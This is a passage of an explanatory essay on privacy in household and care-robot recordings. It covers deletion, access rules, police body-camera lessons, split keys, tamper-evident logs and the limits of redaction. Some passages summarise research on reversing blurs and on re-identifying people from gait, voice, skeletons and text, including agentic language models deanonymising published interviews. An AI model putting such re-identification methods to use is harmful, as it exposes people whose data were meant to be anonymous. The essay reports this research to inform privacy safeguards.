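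Backups extend the retention period. If a company deletes a clip after 30 days but keeps each backup for 60, a copy could remain for 90 days. Restoring an old backup could also bring back clips that customers had deleted, unless the company keeps a list of deletions and reapplies it. A company that tells customers it deletes video after 30 days should include backups in that figure.

A robot can encrypt each clip with a different key, and the company can store the keys separately from the clips. When a clip's retention period ends, the company destroys its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure. It also makes a narrow legal hold practical, because the company can keep the key to the one clip in dispute and destroy the others on schedule.

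The method works only if the company handles the keys carefully. If it uses one key for the whole robot, it can't erase one clip without losing all of them. If it keeps backups of the keys for years, it hasn't really destroyed them. Destroying a key also doesn't erase copies that someone has already decrypted, such as a rosbag on an engineer's laptop or a picture on a labeller's phone. Mistakes are permanent, so an error like South Yorkshire's could make every backup useless at once.

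Data derived from a recording need their own deletion date. A company might erase a video but keep the floor map, body poses and labels that its software or contractors produced from it. To delete these as well, the system has to track which recording each item came from.

A video's influence is hardest to remove once the video has been used to train a model. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without it, which may be very expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to divide the training data into separate groups, train a smaller model on each group and combine their predictions. If a customer withdraws a video, the company has to retrain only the model that used it. But the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on everything, and the method is hard to apply to the large models that control the newest robots.

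A waiting period would prevent some of these problems. If a company waited 90 days before using any household video for training, owners and guests would have time to object, and the company could honour their requests just by deleting a file. But the company would have to store the video for those 90 days, so this makes sense only for people who have agreed to contribute to training. The company should delete everyone else's video long before then.

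## Who may see the records and how misuse is detected

As long as a company keeps a robot's recording, someone has to decide who may open it. Many people can have a good reason to ask, but few of them need the whole recording. For example, if a glass slips from a robot's grip and wets a guest's laptop, the guest may want to know why it slipped. A few lines of the decision log could explain that without showing anyone footage of a child in pyjamas.

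### What each person needs to know

| Who asks | What they may need to know | Least revealing record that usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the robot works and who has connected to it | Fault summary and session log |
| Other residents | Whether anyone has watched them | Session log, then clips in which they appear |
| Bystanders | What the robot recorded of them, or how it hurt them | A list of the recordings, then the clip of the incident |
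| Care staff | Whether a resident needs help | An alert such as "person on floor, room 12" |
| Manufacturer | Why the robot failed | Decision log, then video from around the fault |
| Remote operator | Where the objects and obstacles are | A live view with people blurred, and no stored copy |
| Accident investigator | What caused the accident | Decision and session logs, plus raw recordings of the incident |
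| Insurer | Whether the robot caused the damage | An investigator's written finding |
| Police | Whether someone committed a particular crime | Records from a stated time and place |
| Court | Which side is right about a disputed fact | The records that bear on that fact |

Accident investigators need the most data, since they may have to rerun the robot's neural network on the exact images it received. An insurer needs much less, such as a finding about one spilled glass. If it got months of decision logs instead, it could work out how often the house is empty and raise the premium.

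A doctor may also have good reason to see some of the data. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a web page on values in human-robot interaction, reports that people in healthcare studies were fairly open to giving health professionals direct access when it helped with treatment. A doctor treating someone for repeated falls needs the dates and times of the falls, which the robot can supply without video of the bathroom.

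The same page describes parents who wanted audio or video from a school robot so they could learn about their child's day. Teachers supported this in principle, but often wanted someone to review the recordings first. A review can protect the other children in the class. But if a parent is complaining about a teacher, that teacher should not decide what the parent sees.

### Watching the video before making a statement

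Police departments have argued for years about whether officers under investigation may see the evidence before making a statement. An officer who watches the video first can fit the statement to it, deliberately or not, and may also start to remember details that only the camera picked up.

American departments seem to have become stricter about this. A 2019 analysis of agencies with federal camera grants found that an average of 92% let officers watch the footage first after a critical incident such as a shooting. In a 2023 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research organisation for police leaders, 56% of 156 agencies allowed this in all incidents. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but PERF thinks the fall is too large for their differences to explain.

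PERF changed its advice in 2023 and now recommends that investigators first ask officers what they saw, heard and believed, and then let them watch the video and clarify their account. In Portland, Oregon, internal investigators can't watch the video before that first interview either.

Smith (2024), in *Review of Body-Worn Camera Footage by Officers Following Critical Incidents*, argues on behalf of an association of big-city police chiefs that officers should watch the footage before writing their reports. Smith's reasons are that stress distorts memory and that a lawyer can use an honest mistake to make an officer look like a liar. The worry is justified, since mismatches between an officer's report and the video reduced participants' trust in experiments by Anderson et al. (2025). Even so, the participants preferred officers to write their reports before watching the video.

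Smith also cites a study in which officers wrote reports on simulated incidents, then watched video of them and corrected errors in the reports. Because the officers wrote before they watched, the study supports PERF's approach at least as well as Smith's. Vredeveldt, a legal psychologist, describes a field experiment in which officers could also improve a report by using the video to revise and expand it. Investigators can therefore get an accurate account without letting officers watch first, if they keep both versions and don't treat every small difference as a lie.

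A robot company could use the same procedure for remote operators and care staff. Suppose an operator's video feed froze for a second as the glass slipped. The robot's recording might show the hand clearly, and an operator who watched it first might wrongly accept the blame. An account written before watching the video would record that the operator never saw the slip.

### What happens when police control the video

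In 2023, ProPublica examined all 101 deaths at the hands of US police that a research group had recorded for June 2022. It confirmed that body camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year after the deaths, the authorities or the families had released video for only 33 of those. New York's police department had a policy of releasing video within 30 days of a critical incident, but it had released video of only 64 of 380 incidents and met the deadline twice.

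Departments can have good reasons for keeping a video private, such as an unfinished investigation or the privacy of the person who died. New York's police cited privacy and local laws. The figures don't show how many refusals were justified. But a department that controls the video can release only the parts that help its case. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, first released an edited video that supported their account of a fatal shooting. They released the full video after public pressure, and an advocate who works with families told ProPublica that it showed something very different.

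North Carolina families without a court order have to ask to watch the video at a police station. Police can choose which parts they see, and the officers involved in the death may be in the room. An injured guest would be in a similar position if a robot manufacturer invited them to its office to watch a clip its lawyers had selected. ProPublica reported in a separate investigation that some departments have also kept video from the agencies that investigate police misconduct.

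Written policies on police body cameras rarely gave complainants much help. The Leadership Conference and Upturn's *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015) rated 25 American departments on eight criteria. To get full marks for preventing misuse, a policy had to ban tampering and unauthorised access, and the department had to log or audit every viewing. A 2017 edition covered 75 departments. Only four expressly let people who complained of misconduct view all the relevant video, and none always required officers to write their report before watching the video, according to The Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*. The scorecard is old and rates policies rather than practice, but most of its criteria would work as well for robot manufacturers.

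California's best practices for police cameras advise agencies to forbid staff from viewing recordings for personal use or posting them on social media, and to punish those who do. They also suggest that a supervisor take custody of the camera after a serious use of force, so that the officer under scrutiny doesn't handle the evidence. A robot company could similarly lock a clip as soon as someone reports an injury, so that neither the owner nor the operator can change it.

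Colorado goes further by setting a deadline for releasing recordings. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-190*, which became law in June 2026, anyone can request the recordings of an incident that led to a misconduct complaint. If nobody died, the police must release them to that person within 21 days of the request. The deadline originally ran from the date of the complaint, but a 2021 law changed that, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Measures to Address Law Enforcement Accountability*.

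Requiring a complaint before recordings are released left a gap. According to Roberts, who runs the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, agencies refused reporters' requests for video after three police shootings because nobody had alleged misconduct. Under the 2026 law, when police use of force kills someone, the agency must find the immediate family and give them the recordings within 21 days, even if nobody has complained. Release to anyone else still requires a complaint.

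In *Ion Media Networks, Inc. v. West*, the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the release of footage of a child's death, with the child's head blurred, despite the relatives' objections. The public has a strong interest in seeing how police use force. There is seldom a comparable reason to publish video from someone's kitchen, so Colorado's rule is a good model for giving an injured person access to footage but a bad one for letting anyone request it.

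The police experience supports the rule that whoever is under scrutiny should not have sole control of the record, but it does not show that the other party should have control instead. A robot's owner might want to hide how a cleaner got hurt, and its manufacturer might want to hide that the robot's grip is weak. When either is accused, an independent person is a better choice to control the record.

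Outsiders can check how an organization handles its recordings without publishing any of them. In Minnesota, according to PERF, every police agency must pay for an independent audit of its body camera data every two years. The auditors examine whether the agency classified the data correctly, how it used them and whether it destroyed them on time. The audit results are public, and a local government that finds a pattern of serious failures must suspend the cameras. A robot manufacturer would take such an audit seriously if it risked losing the use of its cameras.

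### Two residents and one recording

Suppose Mara and Jonas share a flat with a robot, and Mara asks for its video of Tuesday evening. The video shows her cooking while Jonas cries on the sofa after a phone call. Her fair claim to a recording of herself conflicts with his fair claim to keep his evening private.

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR lets people ask a controller for a copy of their personal data. If the video is on the manufacturer's server, Mara can ask the manufacturer, which normally has a month to respond. The copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, so the manufacturer should try to give her the parts that concern her while protecting Jonas, for example by masking him, instead of refusing the whole request. She has no right under Article 15 to video that shows only Jonas.

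The manufacturer also has to confirm that Mara is the woman in the video. Asking her for a photograph would mean collecting more data about her, so it might be better to ask what she was wearing and when she came home.

An app login can make all this care pointless. If Mara set up the robot, she may be able to watch the full video in the app immediately, without anyone considering Jonas's interests. If Jonas set it up, she may see nothing. The husband in Taiwan used this kind of access to watch his wife through their vacuum. The GDPR's household exemption will usually cover what one flatmate does in the app, so protection has to come from the app's design.

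In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people who live together to help design that protection. Fifteen American households, 36 people aged 3 to 67, came to a laboratory furnished like a living room. Each household met a wheeled robot with a screen, which a researcher openly controlled. Participants marked on a plan of their own home where the robot could go, discussed situations in which it might reveal something private, and suggested features that would prevent this. The researcher could make the robot act out some of their ideas.

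Li and colleagues recommend, based on these sessions, that each resident have a separate profile with its own login, and that the robot share stored data only with people to whom the data are relevant, such as those who appear in a video or who asked the robot to save something. Participants also suggested logging each resident's access, alerting people when someone else uses the camera, and adding a guest mode that keeps visitors out of the household's data. Some parents of older children wanted to review their child's conversations with the robot.

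These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has tested them in a home. The participants were mostly white and well educated, and met the robot only once. Many said they would not want a robot that needed so much managing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that too many settings can overwhelm people, so the default settings would have to protect a flatmate who never opens the app.

Limiting access to the people who appear in a recording also has a drawback, because the robot has to identify them. It could use face recognition, but then it would store a biometric template of each resident and scan every guest. Some participants accepted this in return for control over their own data, while others objected to the robot storing their voice or face. Residents could instead mark themselves by hand, at least in the few clips that a trigger has saved.

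The rule doesn't settle Mara's request either, since she and Jonas both appear in the clip. An abusive partner who appears in a video of an argument would also qualify to see it. A robot could let each person see a version that masks the other, and show the original only if both agree. If one of them alleges violence, the alleged abuser should not be able to block access to the original, so an independent reviewer would need the power to release it.

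### Police requests for robot video

The best-documented case of police using a delivery robot's video began in February 2023, when two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics robot in Hollywood. Serve reported the attempt. According to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, an employee emailed the robot's video to the police in March, and the company uploaded video in July in response to a subpoena. According to other emails, that employee was the robot's remote driver. The two men were convicted.

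Serve had a good reason to share this video, because it was the victim and the recording showed the crime. The Los Angeles police told 404 Media they knew of no similar incidents, so the case is not evidence that they routinely watch the streets through delivery robots. *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (Quintana, 2023) reports that the police also said they receive such footage only when the robot company is the victim. But this account of past practice doesn't limit what the police may ask for in the future.

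Serve's privacy policy at the time set no clear limit either. It let the company share information with police when it thought this necessary to protect the rights, property or safety of Serve, the people who interact with it, or the public. Serve said it routinely deleted camera video but did not say after how long. The policy also did not cover what would happen if detectives asked for everything the robots had filmed near a protest.

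American police generally need a warrant to search a home, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get and often requires no judge's approval in advance. If a home robot's video is on the manufacturer's server, police can seek it from the company instead of searching the home. Federal law generally requires a warrant for the contents of stored communications, but it is unclear whether a robot's footage always counts. Courts should require a warrant for this footage, because uploading video of a bedroom does not make it less private.

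A warrant requirement also doesn't stop a company from sharing recordings voluntarily. In 2022, Amazon told a US senator that its Ring business had given customers' videos to police 11 times that year without the owners' consent, in what it considered emergencies. Sharing is justified if someone's life is in danger and there is no time to get a warrant. A manufacturer should still record each decision to share, tell the household afterwards, and let an outsider check whether there was an emergency.

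An owner can usually also hand over video without a warrant, even if it shows a guest who would have refused. Banning this would be a mistake, because it can protect someone who has been attacked at home. But the police should ask for as little as possible. They may need only one line of derived data to find out whether anyone was at home at 18:42.

### Splitting the key

Access rules work better if people who want to break them can't open the recordings. Encryption offers little protection from the manufacturer if the manufacturer has the key. Splitting the key between several parties prevents any one of them from opening a recording alone.

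The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The robot picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives the household the point (1, 11), the manufacturer the point (2, 15), and an independent custodian the point (3, 19). The robot then erases the key and the line.

Any two points determine a line. The household and the custodian can calculate that y rises by 8 between x = 1 and x = 3, so the slope is 4 and the line starts at 11 − 4 = 7. A single point reveals nothing useful, because a line from any starting value can pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so one share doesn't narrow down the possibilities at all.

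If the key were split among the manufacturer, the household and the custodian, an engineer could not browse stored videos alone, as Ring's staff once could. If the manufacturer refused to show the injured guest a clip, the household and the custodian could open it together. If the household refused, the manufacturer and the custodian could open it. Police who served a warrant on the manufacturer alone would get a file they could not read.

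The method fails if two holders work together. For example, an owner and a manufacturer could open a video of a guest without asking the custodian. In a shared home, someone has to hold the household's share, and if that person is an abusive partner, the victim needs another way to reach the custodian. The manufacturer also writes the robot's software, which could secretly keep a copy of the whole key. A split key protects only stored recordings, because a remote operator has to see the live picture.

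### Approvals that expire

Most people who need a recording need it only briefly. A support engineer might ask to see 40 seconds of video to repair the robot's grip. If the owner approves, the engineer can receive a digital pass that names the engineer, the clip and the reason, and expires two hours later. The server checks the pass each time the engineer opens the clip and refuses access after it expires. An operator's pass can expire at the time the owner scheduled, which also ends a session that someone forgot to close.

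The server or the robot has to check the pass. Ecovacs's PIN was easy to bypass because only the phone app checked it. Even with a well-designed pass, the owner can't recall a copy that the engineer has already made, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading them. The owner's approval also doesn't mean that the guests agreed.

### Reading the session log

A session log can help catch people who have permission to view recordings but no good reason to do so. Each entry should give the person's name, the time, the recording they opened, their stated reason, the approval they used and whether they made a copy. Software can then look for patterns, such as an engineer opening bedroom videos from dozens of homes without a repair request for any of them.

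People in the recordings can also help detect misuse. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but usually not which employees had done so. By the same reasoning, a guest could ask a robot manufacturer when its staff opened the video of the spilled glass. The manufacturer may withhold the employees' names from the guest, but an investigator should be able to see them.

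A log records which account was used, so if six operators share one login, nobody can tell from the log which of them was watching. The log also doesn't show what happens to a video after someone downloads it, so the company should require a separate approval for each download.

### Hash chains

The manufacturer usually holds the session log and may want to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Changing one letter of the data changes the code completely, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible.

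Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, applies this method to a robot's record of the objects around it and how they relate to each other. The code for each entry is:

h(i) = SHA-256(v, i, h(i−1), u(i))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, v is the version of the file format, i is the entry's position in the log, and u(i) is the entry itself. Including h(i−1), the code of the previous entry, ties each entry to everything earlier in the log.

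Suppose entry 51 shows that an operator connected at 18:40, and entry 52 shows that the glass slipped. If someone changes 18:40 to 18:50, entry 51 no longer matches its code. If they also calculate a new code for entry 51, it won't match the one stored in entry 52. If they delete entry 51 instead, the numbering jumps from 50 to 52, and the code stored in entry 52 doesn't match entry 50's.

Li tested the design on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot. The design detected all 412 corrupted records inserted for the test, and its log took up only 1.72% more space than an ordinary one. Checking 500 entries took about 0.14 seconds. At that speed, checking the 288,000 entries in an eight-hour decision log would take about 80 seconds.

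Writing the log was much slower. The prototype took 52 seconds to add 500 entries because it rechecked the whole chain before each one. A robot making ten entries a second would produce 500 in 50 seconds, so the prototype would already be falling behind. Li suggests adding entries in batches or checking only from a recent, trusted point, which should fix this.

A more serious weakness is that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every code after it, so that the new chain looks valid. They can also cut entries off the end, since nothing later refers to them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), on logs for AI agents, makes the same point about Amazon's cloud logging service, which protects logs well but requires users to trust Amazon. This doesn't work if the company keeping the log is a party to the dispute, as a robot manufacturer often would be.

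The robot can solve this by sending its latest code to someone outside the company at regular intervals. A SHA-256 code is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute would use about 46 kilobytes a day. If the manufacturer later rewrote Tuesday's log, the new codes would not match those the outsider received on Tuesday. The codes don't reveal what happened in the home, and if the robot sends them at fixed times, their timing doesn't reveal when there was activity.

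A dishonest company could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which several independent witnesses must sign each code before anyone accepts it. The company would then have to persuade enough witnesses to sign both versions.

Some logging designs protect earlier entries even if an intruder takes over the robot itself. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) describes an earlier design of this kind by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. In such designs, the robot protects each entry with a secret key, uses a hash function to turn that key into the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over at 18:40 can find the current key but can't calculate the earlier ones, so the entries from before 18:40 are safe, although anything the robot logs afterwards may be false.

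The company can also delete videos on schedule without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains only the hash of each video. If the company adds a record of each deletion to the chain, an investigator can tell a routine deletion from a suspicious gap.

### When the original entry is false

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after the robot wrote it, but not that the entry was true. A faulty sensor might report a grip of 6 newtons when the real force was 3.5. A manufacturer could also program its robots not to log certain connections, and the chain would still be unbroken and correctly numbered, with no sign that those connections were missing.

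The only way to detect this is to compare the log with something the same person doesn't control. A recorder wired directly to the motors can log the grip independently of the software. An operator's workstation can keep its own log of each session, which is useful if a different company employs the operator. In the home, the internet router can measure how much data the robot sends. An 11-minute session through one camera at 4 megabits a second sends about 330 megabytes, so a large upload at three in the morning would be suspicious if the session log showed nobody connected. The router would not reveal who was watching, though, and it would miss the upload if the robot had its own mobile connection, as the Hookii lawnmower did.

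## What redaction removes and what it misses

Access rules control who can open a robot's recording, and redaction limits what they learn about the people in it. 1X says that NEO can blur people so a remote operator does not see them. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, for a humanoid shown at events, promises that if the robot has to keep data for "forensic replay", its systems will automatically redact or blur faces. The blur may not hide the visitors, or it may hide what an investigator needs to see.

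### When to redact

A company can redact a recording before storing it, while storing it, or when giving someone a copy.

| Moment | Evidence that survives | Who people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| In the sensor, before storage | Derived data or a degraded picture | The manufacturer, whose detection software has to work |
| On storage, with a sealed original | A redacted copy for everyday use and an encrypted full recording | The manufacturer and whoever holds the keys |
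| On release | The full recording | Everyone at the company who can open it, and whoever prepares the copy |

Redacting in the sensor protects privacy best, because nobody can leak, steal or subpoena a picture that the robot never stored. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of research on first-person cameras, describes several ways to do it. One design passes on only abstract information about the scene. Another lowers the resolution until the picture shows little beyond what software needs to recognise an activity. A third switches the camera off when it detects something sensitive. Researchers studying people's diets have also stored written descriptions of meals instead of pictures. However, mistakes are permanent. If the sensor reports "person seated" when someone is lying on the floor, nobody can use a picture to correct it.

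Redacting recordings when the robot stores them avoids this problem. It saves a blurred copy for repair engineers and an encrypted original that nobody can open without special approval.

Redacting recordings only when they are released preserves all the evidence but doesn't protect people from insiders who can view the originals. The Ring employee who watched women in their bedrooms would still have seen the unredacted videos.

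### Blurs, blocks and black boxes

The most common way to hide a face is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. This spreads out most of the detail without destroying it. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have brightness 10 and 30, a blur that mixes three quarters of each with a quarter of the other turns them into 15 and 25. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the original values by solving two equations.

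If two pixels have an average brightness of 20, pixelation sets both to 20, so the original values could have been 10 and 30 or 0 and 40. A solid mask makes both pixels black, which leaves no information about their original values.

Blurring software rounds its results, which loses some information, but often not enough to prevent the blur from being reversed. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on digits and number plates, because reconstructing real people's faces would have been unethical. A plate reader recognised 35% of the characters on lightly blurred plates, and 88% after the researchers reversed the blur. On plates pixelated into a four-by-four grid, it recognised 24.6% both before and after they tried to reverse the pixelation, close to the 22% it scored when each plate was a single flat colour.

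The attack assumed that the attacker knew the exact blur settings. A manufacturer's engineers would know them, and an outsider might guess them. The results may not apply exactly to faces, but they are a good reason to choose coarse pixelation or a solid mask.

Coarse pixelation also leaves pictures useful for training software. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in which each face was replaced with a single average colour, and its accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 75.4%. Software that estimates body poses lost somewhat more accuracy.

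### Faces the software misses

Software can hide only the faces it finds. Suppose a detector finds a face in 99% of frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so the detector misses the face in about three of them. If the misses were independent, about 95% of such clips would show the face uncovered at least once (1 − 0.99^300), and one clear frame can be enough to identify someone.

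Few face detectors find 99% of faces in difficult footage. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) reports that RetinaFace, a widely used detector, found over 99% of faces in a sample of typical frames from head-mounted cameras, but only a little over 87% in the most challenging sessions. For *RoboCap-10k* (2026), Hughes, Ali and colleagues used hat-mounted cameras to film people at work in places such as bakeries and garages, and RetinaFace found only 25% of the faces. A detector they trained on about 1,000 hours of their own footage found 77%, but only 51% of the smallest faces.

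Many detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level, while the hat cameras film people from above and at the distorted edges of a fisheye lens. A robot vacuum films upward from the floor, so its manufacturer should measure a detector's accuracy on footage from the robot. Accuracy also depends on the detector's settings. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports that EgoBlur, a detector made for first-person video, misses many objects in driving footage at its default threshold.

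Hughes and colleagues could have detected 88% of faces by accepting four times as many false alarms. They chose a stricter setting because a false alarm often blurs a hand or the object it is holding, which the videos are meant to show. Even at the stricter setting, the detector produces 0.05 false alarms per frame, or 1.5 per second for each camera.

Real misses cluster, so the 95% calculation is too simple. If a raised arm or a dim corner hides a face in one frame, it probably will in the next frame too. Suppose a detector finds the face in every frame of 99 clips and in no frame of the hundredth. Its average is still 99%, and only 1% of clips contain a miss, but that one clip shows the person's face unredacted throughout.

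Tracking helps cover faces that the detector misses in scattered frames. If the detector finds a face in frames 119 and 126, tracking software can work out where it was in between and cover it there too. Hughes and colleagues track each face both forwards and backwards through the video. *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person video of emergency medical work, adds a tracking pass because the first detector can miss faces that are side-on or partly hidden.

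Tracking would fix almost all of a detector's misses if they were independent, since a detector that finds 77% of faces would then miss the same face five times in a row only about once in 1,700 attempts. The failures that remain are clustered. For example, if a child sits half hidden behind a chair for the whole clip, the detector may never find the face, which leaves nothing to track. Tracking backwards also requires later frames, so it can improve a stored clip but not a remote operator's live view.

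### The cost of checking by hand

People can catch what the software misses, but it takes them a long time. *Ego4D* (2021), a collection of more than 3,000 hours of first-person video, reports that one university used commercial detection software and human reviewers to de-identify 500 hours of video. This took 780 hours, or about 1.6 hours for each hour of video. Two full reviews took 500 of those hours, and covering missed faces and other sensitive details in 35 hours of video took another 50. Better detectors may have reduced the work since then.

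At that rate, the roughly 122 hours of video that one Washington police officer records in a year would take 190 hours to redact. Redacting a year of video from 1,000 officers would take about 110 people working full-time. Police may need even longer per hour of video, because they also have to remove names and addresses from the audio.

Police departments normally redact only the videos that someone requests. This approach failed in Seattle in 2014, when a programmer, Tim Clemans, requested essentially the whole police video archive, which was too much to redact by hand. In 2015 the department began posting body camera videos on YouTube with the entire picture blurred and the sound removed, so that people could find the incident they wanted and request a clearer copy. This worked well for bulk requests, but the blurred versions were of little use as evidence.

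A robot company can avoid most of this work by saving less video. Eight hours of video from each of four cameras would take about 50 hours to redact, while a one-minute clip from the same cameras would take about six minutes. Reviewing by hand also intrudes on privacy because a stranger has to watch the unredacted video, and the workers who leaked the Roomba pictures had been hired to look at them.

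### Recognising people without their faces

Hiding the face leaves the clothes, the body and the way someone walks visible. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 50 clips of people. Recognition software used images of each person from the start of the original clip to look for the same person near the end of the redacted clips. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

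| Method | Matched by appearance | Matched by face | Matched by gait | Similarity of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 95% | 98% | 83% | 100% by definition |
| Blur over the whole person | 79% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
| Grey mask over the whole person | 6% | 4% | 21% | 45% |
| Synthetic face only | 98% | 22% | 77% | 86% |
| Synthetic person (the researchers' method) | 25% | 5% | 43% | 61% |

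The last column compares what action-recognition software detected before and after redaction. A synthetic face preserved the action well and hid the face fairly well, but software could still match nearly everyone by their appearance. Blurring the whole body obscured much of the action and still left most people recognisable. The grey mask hid people best but lost the most action.

The test made identification easier by giving the attacker a clear picture of each person from the same clip, usually in the same clothes. In first-person video from a museum, the software matched only 29% of people even without redaction. But someone trying to identify a person in a household video may not need software. If two people live in the flat and one is much taller, a grey silhouette is enough to tell them apart.

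Gait is hard to hide because it is part of the movement that the redacted video is meant to preserve. *StablePrivacy* (2026), another method that replaces whole people, cut the success rate of gait recognition from 24.7% to 13.0% in one test. The paper predicts some leakage from any method that keeps a person's pose.

Depth camera and lidar data can also identify people, although companies often promote these sensors as privacy-friendly. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) recorded 199 people walking past eight kinds of sensor. Within a single session, the best systems identified more than 99% of walks from depth or lidar data. No system exceeded 80% when recognising people from a session in a different month, but depth cameras often beat ordinary video by more than ten percentage points. The recognition software used only people's outlines, which a depth camera captures cleanly.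 *Face in the Beam* (2026) also linked the sparse face shapes in car lidar scans to ordinary photographs more often than expected by chance.

A pose skeleton, a stick figure made from the positions of someone's joints, also removes their clothes and outline. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that software can still identify about 80% of the 40 people in a standard collection from their joint positions alone. The paper's own method alters the movements to disguise people. On the altered movements, the strongest attacker still identified the person in 49% of clips, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, and ordinary software could recognise only 37% of the actions. A manufacturer that stores skeletons instead of video exposes much less of family life, but it should not call the data anonymous.

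### Voices and transcripts

Software can disguise a voice by making it sound like someone else while keeping the words and emotion. Researchers test the disguise by having attack software decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They report the equal error rate, which is the attack software's error rate when it is set to accept false matches at the same rate as it rejects true ones. This ranges from 0% for perfect recognition to 50% for guessing.

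Earlier tests had made voice disguises look better than they were. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the best attackers cut their error rate in identifying speakers by 25–44% compared with the standard attack. The best disguises still kept that rate above 25%, which is moderate protection. Disguising a voice is difficult partly because a speaker's characteristic timing and rhythm can identify them even after software has changed the sound of their voice, according to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026).

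Transcribing a recording removes the voice, and software can then delete the names. But the remaining details may still identify the speaker when combined, as *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) points out. For example, a neighbour could recognise a woman who mentions her twins, her night shifts at the fire station and her new hip.

AI models that can search the web make it easier to identify people from anonymised text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, in some cases identifying the exact person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews, and its first pass named an individual with high confidence in 61 of them, or about 5%. Some of those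 names may be wrong. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify because they publish their work, so the rate for kitchen conversations could be lower. A robot that saves only the commands it receives avoids most of the risk.

### What the room reveals

A video with every person removed still shows their home. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people and found that AI models inferred private facts about them better than human participants did. The models' estimates of income depended partly on the objects around the person. Inferring such facts is a different harm from identifying someone, but an insurer or a burglar might find the facts just as useful as an identity.

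Software could also mask revealing objects, such as the bank letter on the table in the spilled-glass example, but it has to recognise them first. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) found that all 12 AI models it tested got worse at spotting sensitive items as rooms became more cluttered. *VeilLens* (2026), a tool that finds and alters revealing details in photographs, reduced a standard privacy-risk score from 0.314 to 0.161, leaving about half of the measured risk. Cropping the video to the area around the accident may work better than trying to find and mask every revealing object, as long as the crop includes the cause.

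### What investigators lose

Suppose a care robot helps a resident out of a chair, and she later says it hurt her arm. The carer says she seemed comfortable. Her expression in the recording may be the best evidence of who is right, and masking her face would hide it.

Some redaction methods try to change a face's identity while keeping its expression, but they are not yet good enough to rely on. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, compared 12 of them. Only three were useful, and these stopped face-recognition software from matching 93–96% of faces. The other nine protected at most 27%.

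One of the three useful methods generates a new face. It scored only 0.53 for preserving expression, on a scale where 1 means that expression-reading software gives the same result before and after redaction. The other two scored 0.74 and 0.79. They make small pixel changes that disrupt recognition software, so a neighbour could probably still recognise the resident.

A synthetic face can be worse evidence than a black box drawn over the real one. Investigators can see that a black box hides something, but if the software gives a frightened woman a calm face, they may believe she was calm. Any company that uses synthetic faces or bodies should label the video clearly and never offer it as proof of how someone felt.

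Masking a hand can hide the cause of an injury. If the resident has a bruise on her wrist, investigators need to know whether the robot or the carer gripped it. The decision log would record the force in the robot's hand but not in the carer's. Replacing the carer with a synthetic person does not help much, because the limbs may end up in a different position, and a shift of a few centimetres could put a hand beside the wrist instead of on it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, their method scored only 0.54 for keeping people's joints in the right place, where 1 is a perfect match.

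Redaction also interferes with rerunning the robot's neural network after an accident, because the network could produce a different output if a face is blurred. The blurred recordings that Cognite promises could show where the robot and the visitors were, but rerunning the network on them might not reproduce the robot's decision.

### The case for sealed originals

Keeping an encrypted original solves several of these problems. The company can redact the working copy heavily, because engineers can do most repairs with it and an investigator can open the original if a dispute depends on a face or a hand. The company can also use the original to correct mistakes in the redacted copy, such as a face that the software missed.

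Opening the original recording doesn't have to expose everyone in it. An unrelated system for smart glasses, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), hides bystanders reversibly. A trusted third party, which never receives the raw video, releases keys that each restore one person for one period of time. In the spilled-glass case, a key could restore the guest for the ten seconds around the accident and leave the child in pyjamas hidden. This works only if the software detected and separated the people correctly.

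The main objection is that a sealed original still exists. A thief could steal the file and the keys, a court could order the company to open it, and the people who hold the keys could abuse them. Both the original and the redacted copy remain personal data under the GDPR, so the company needs a legal basis and a deletion date for each. Sealing may also make a company less careful about what it keeps, because an encrypted archive feels safe.

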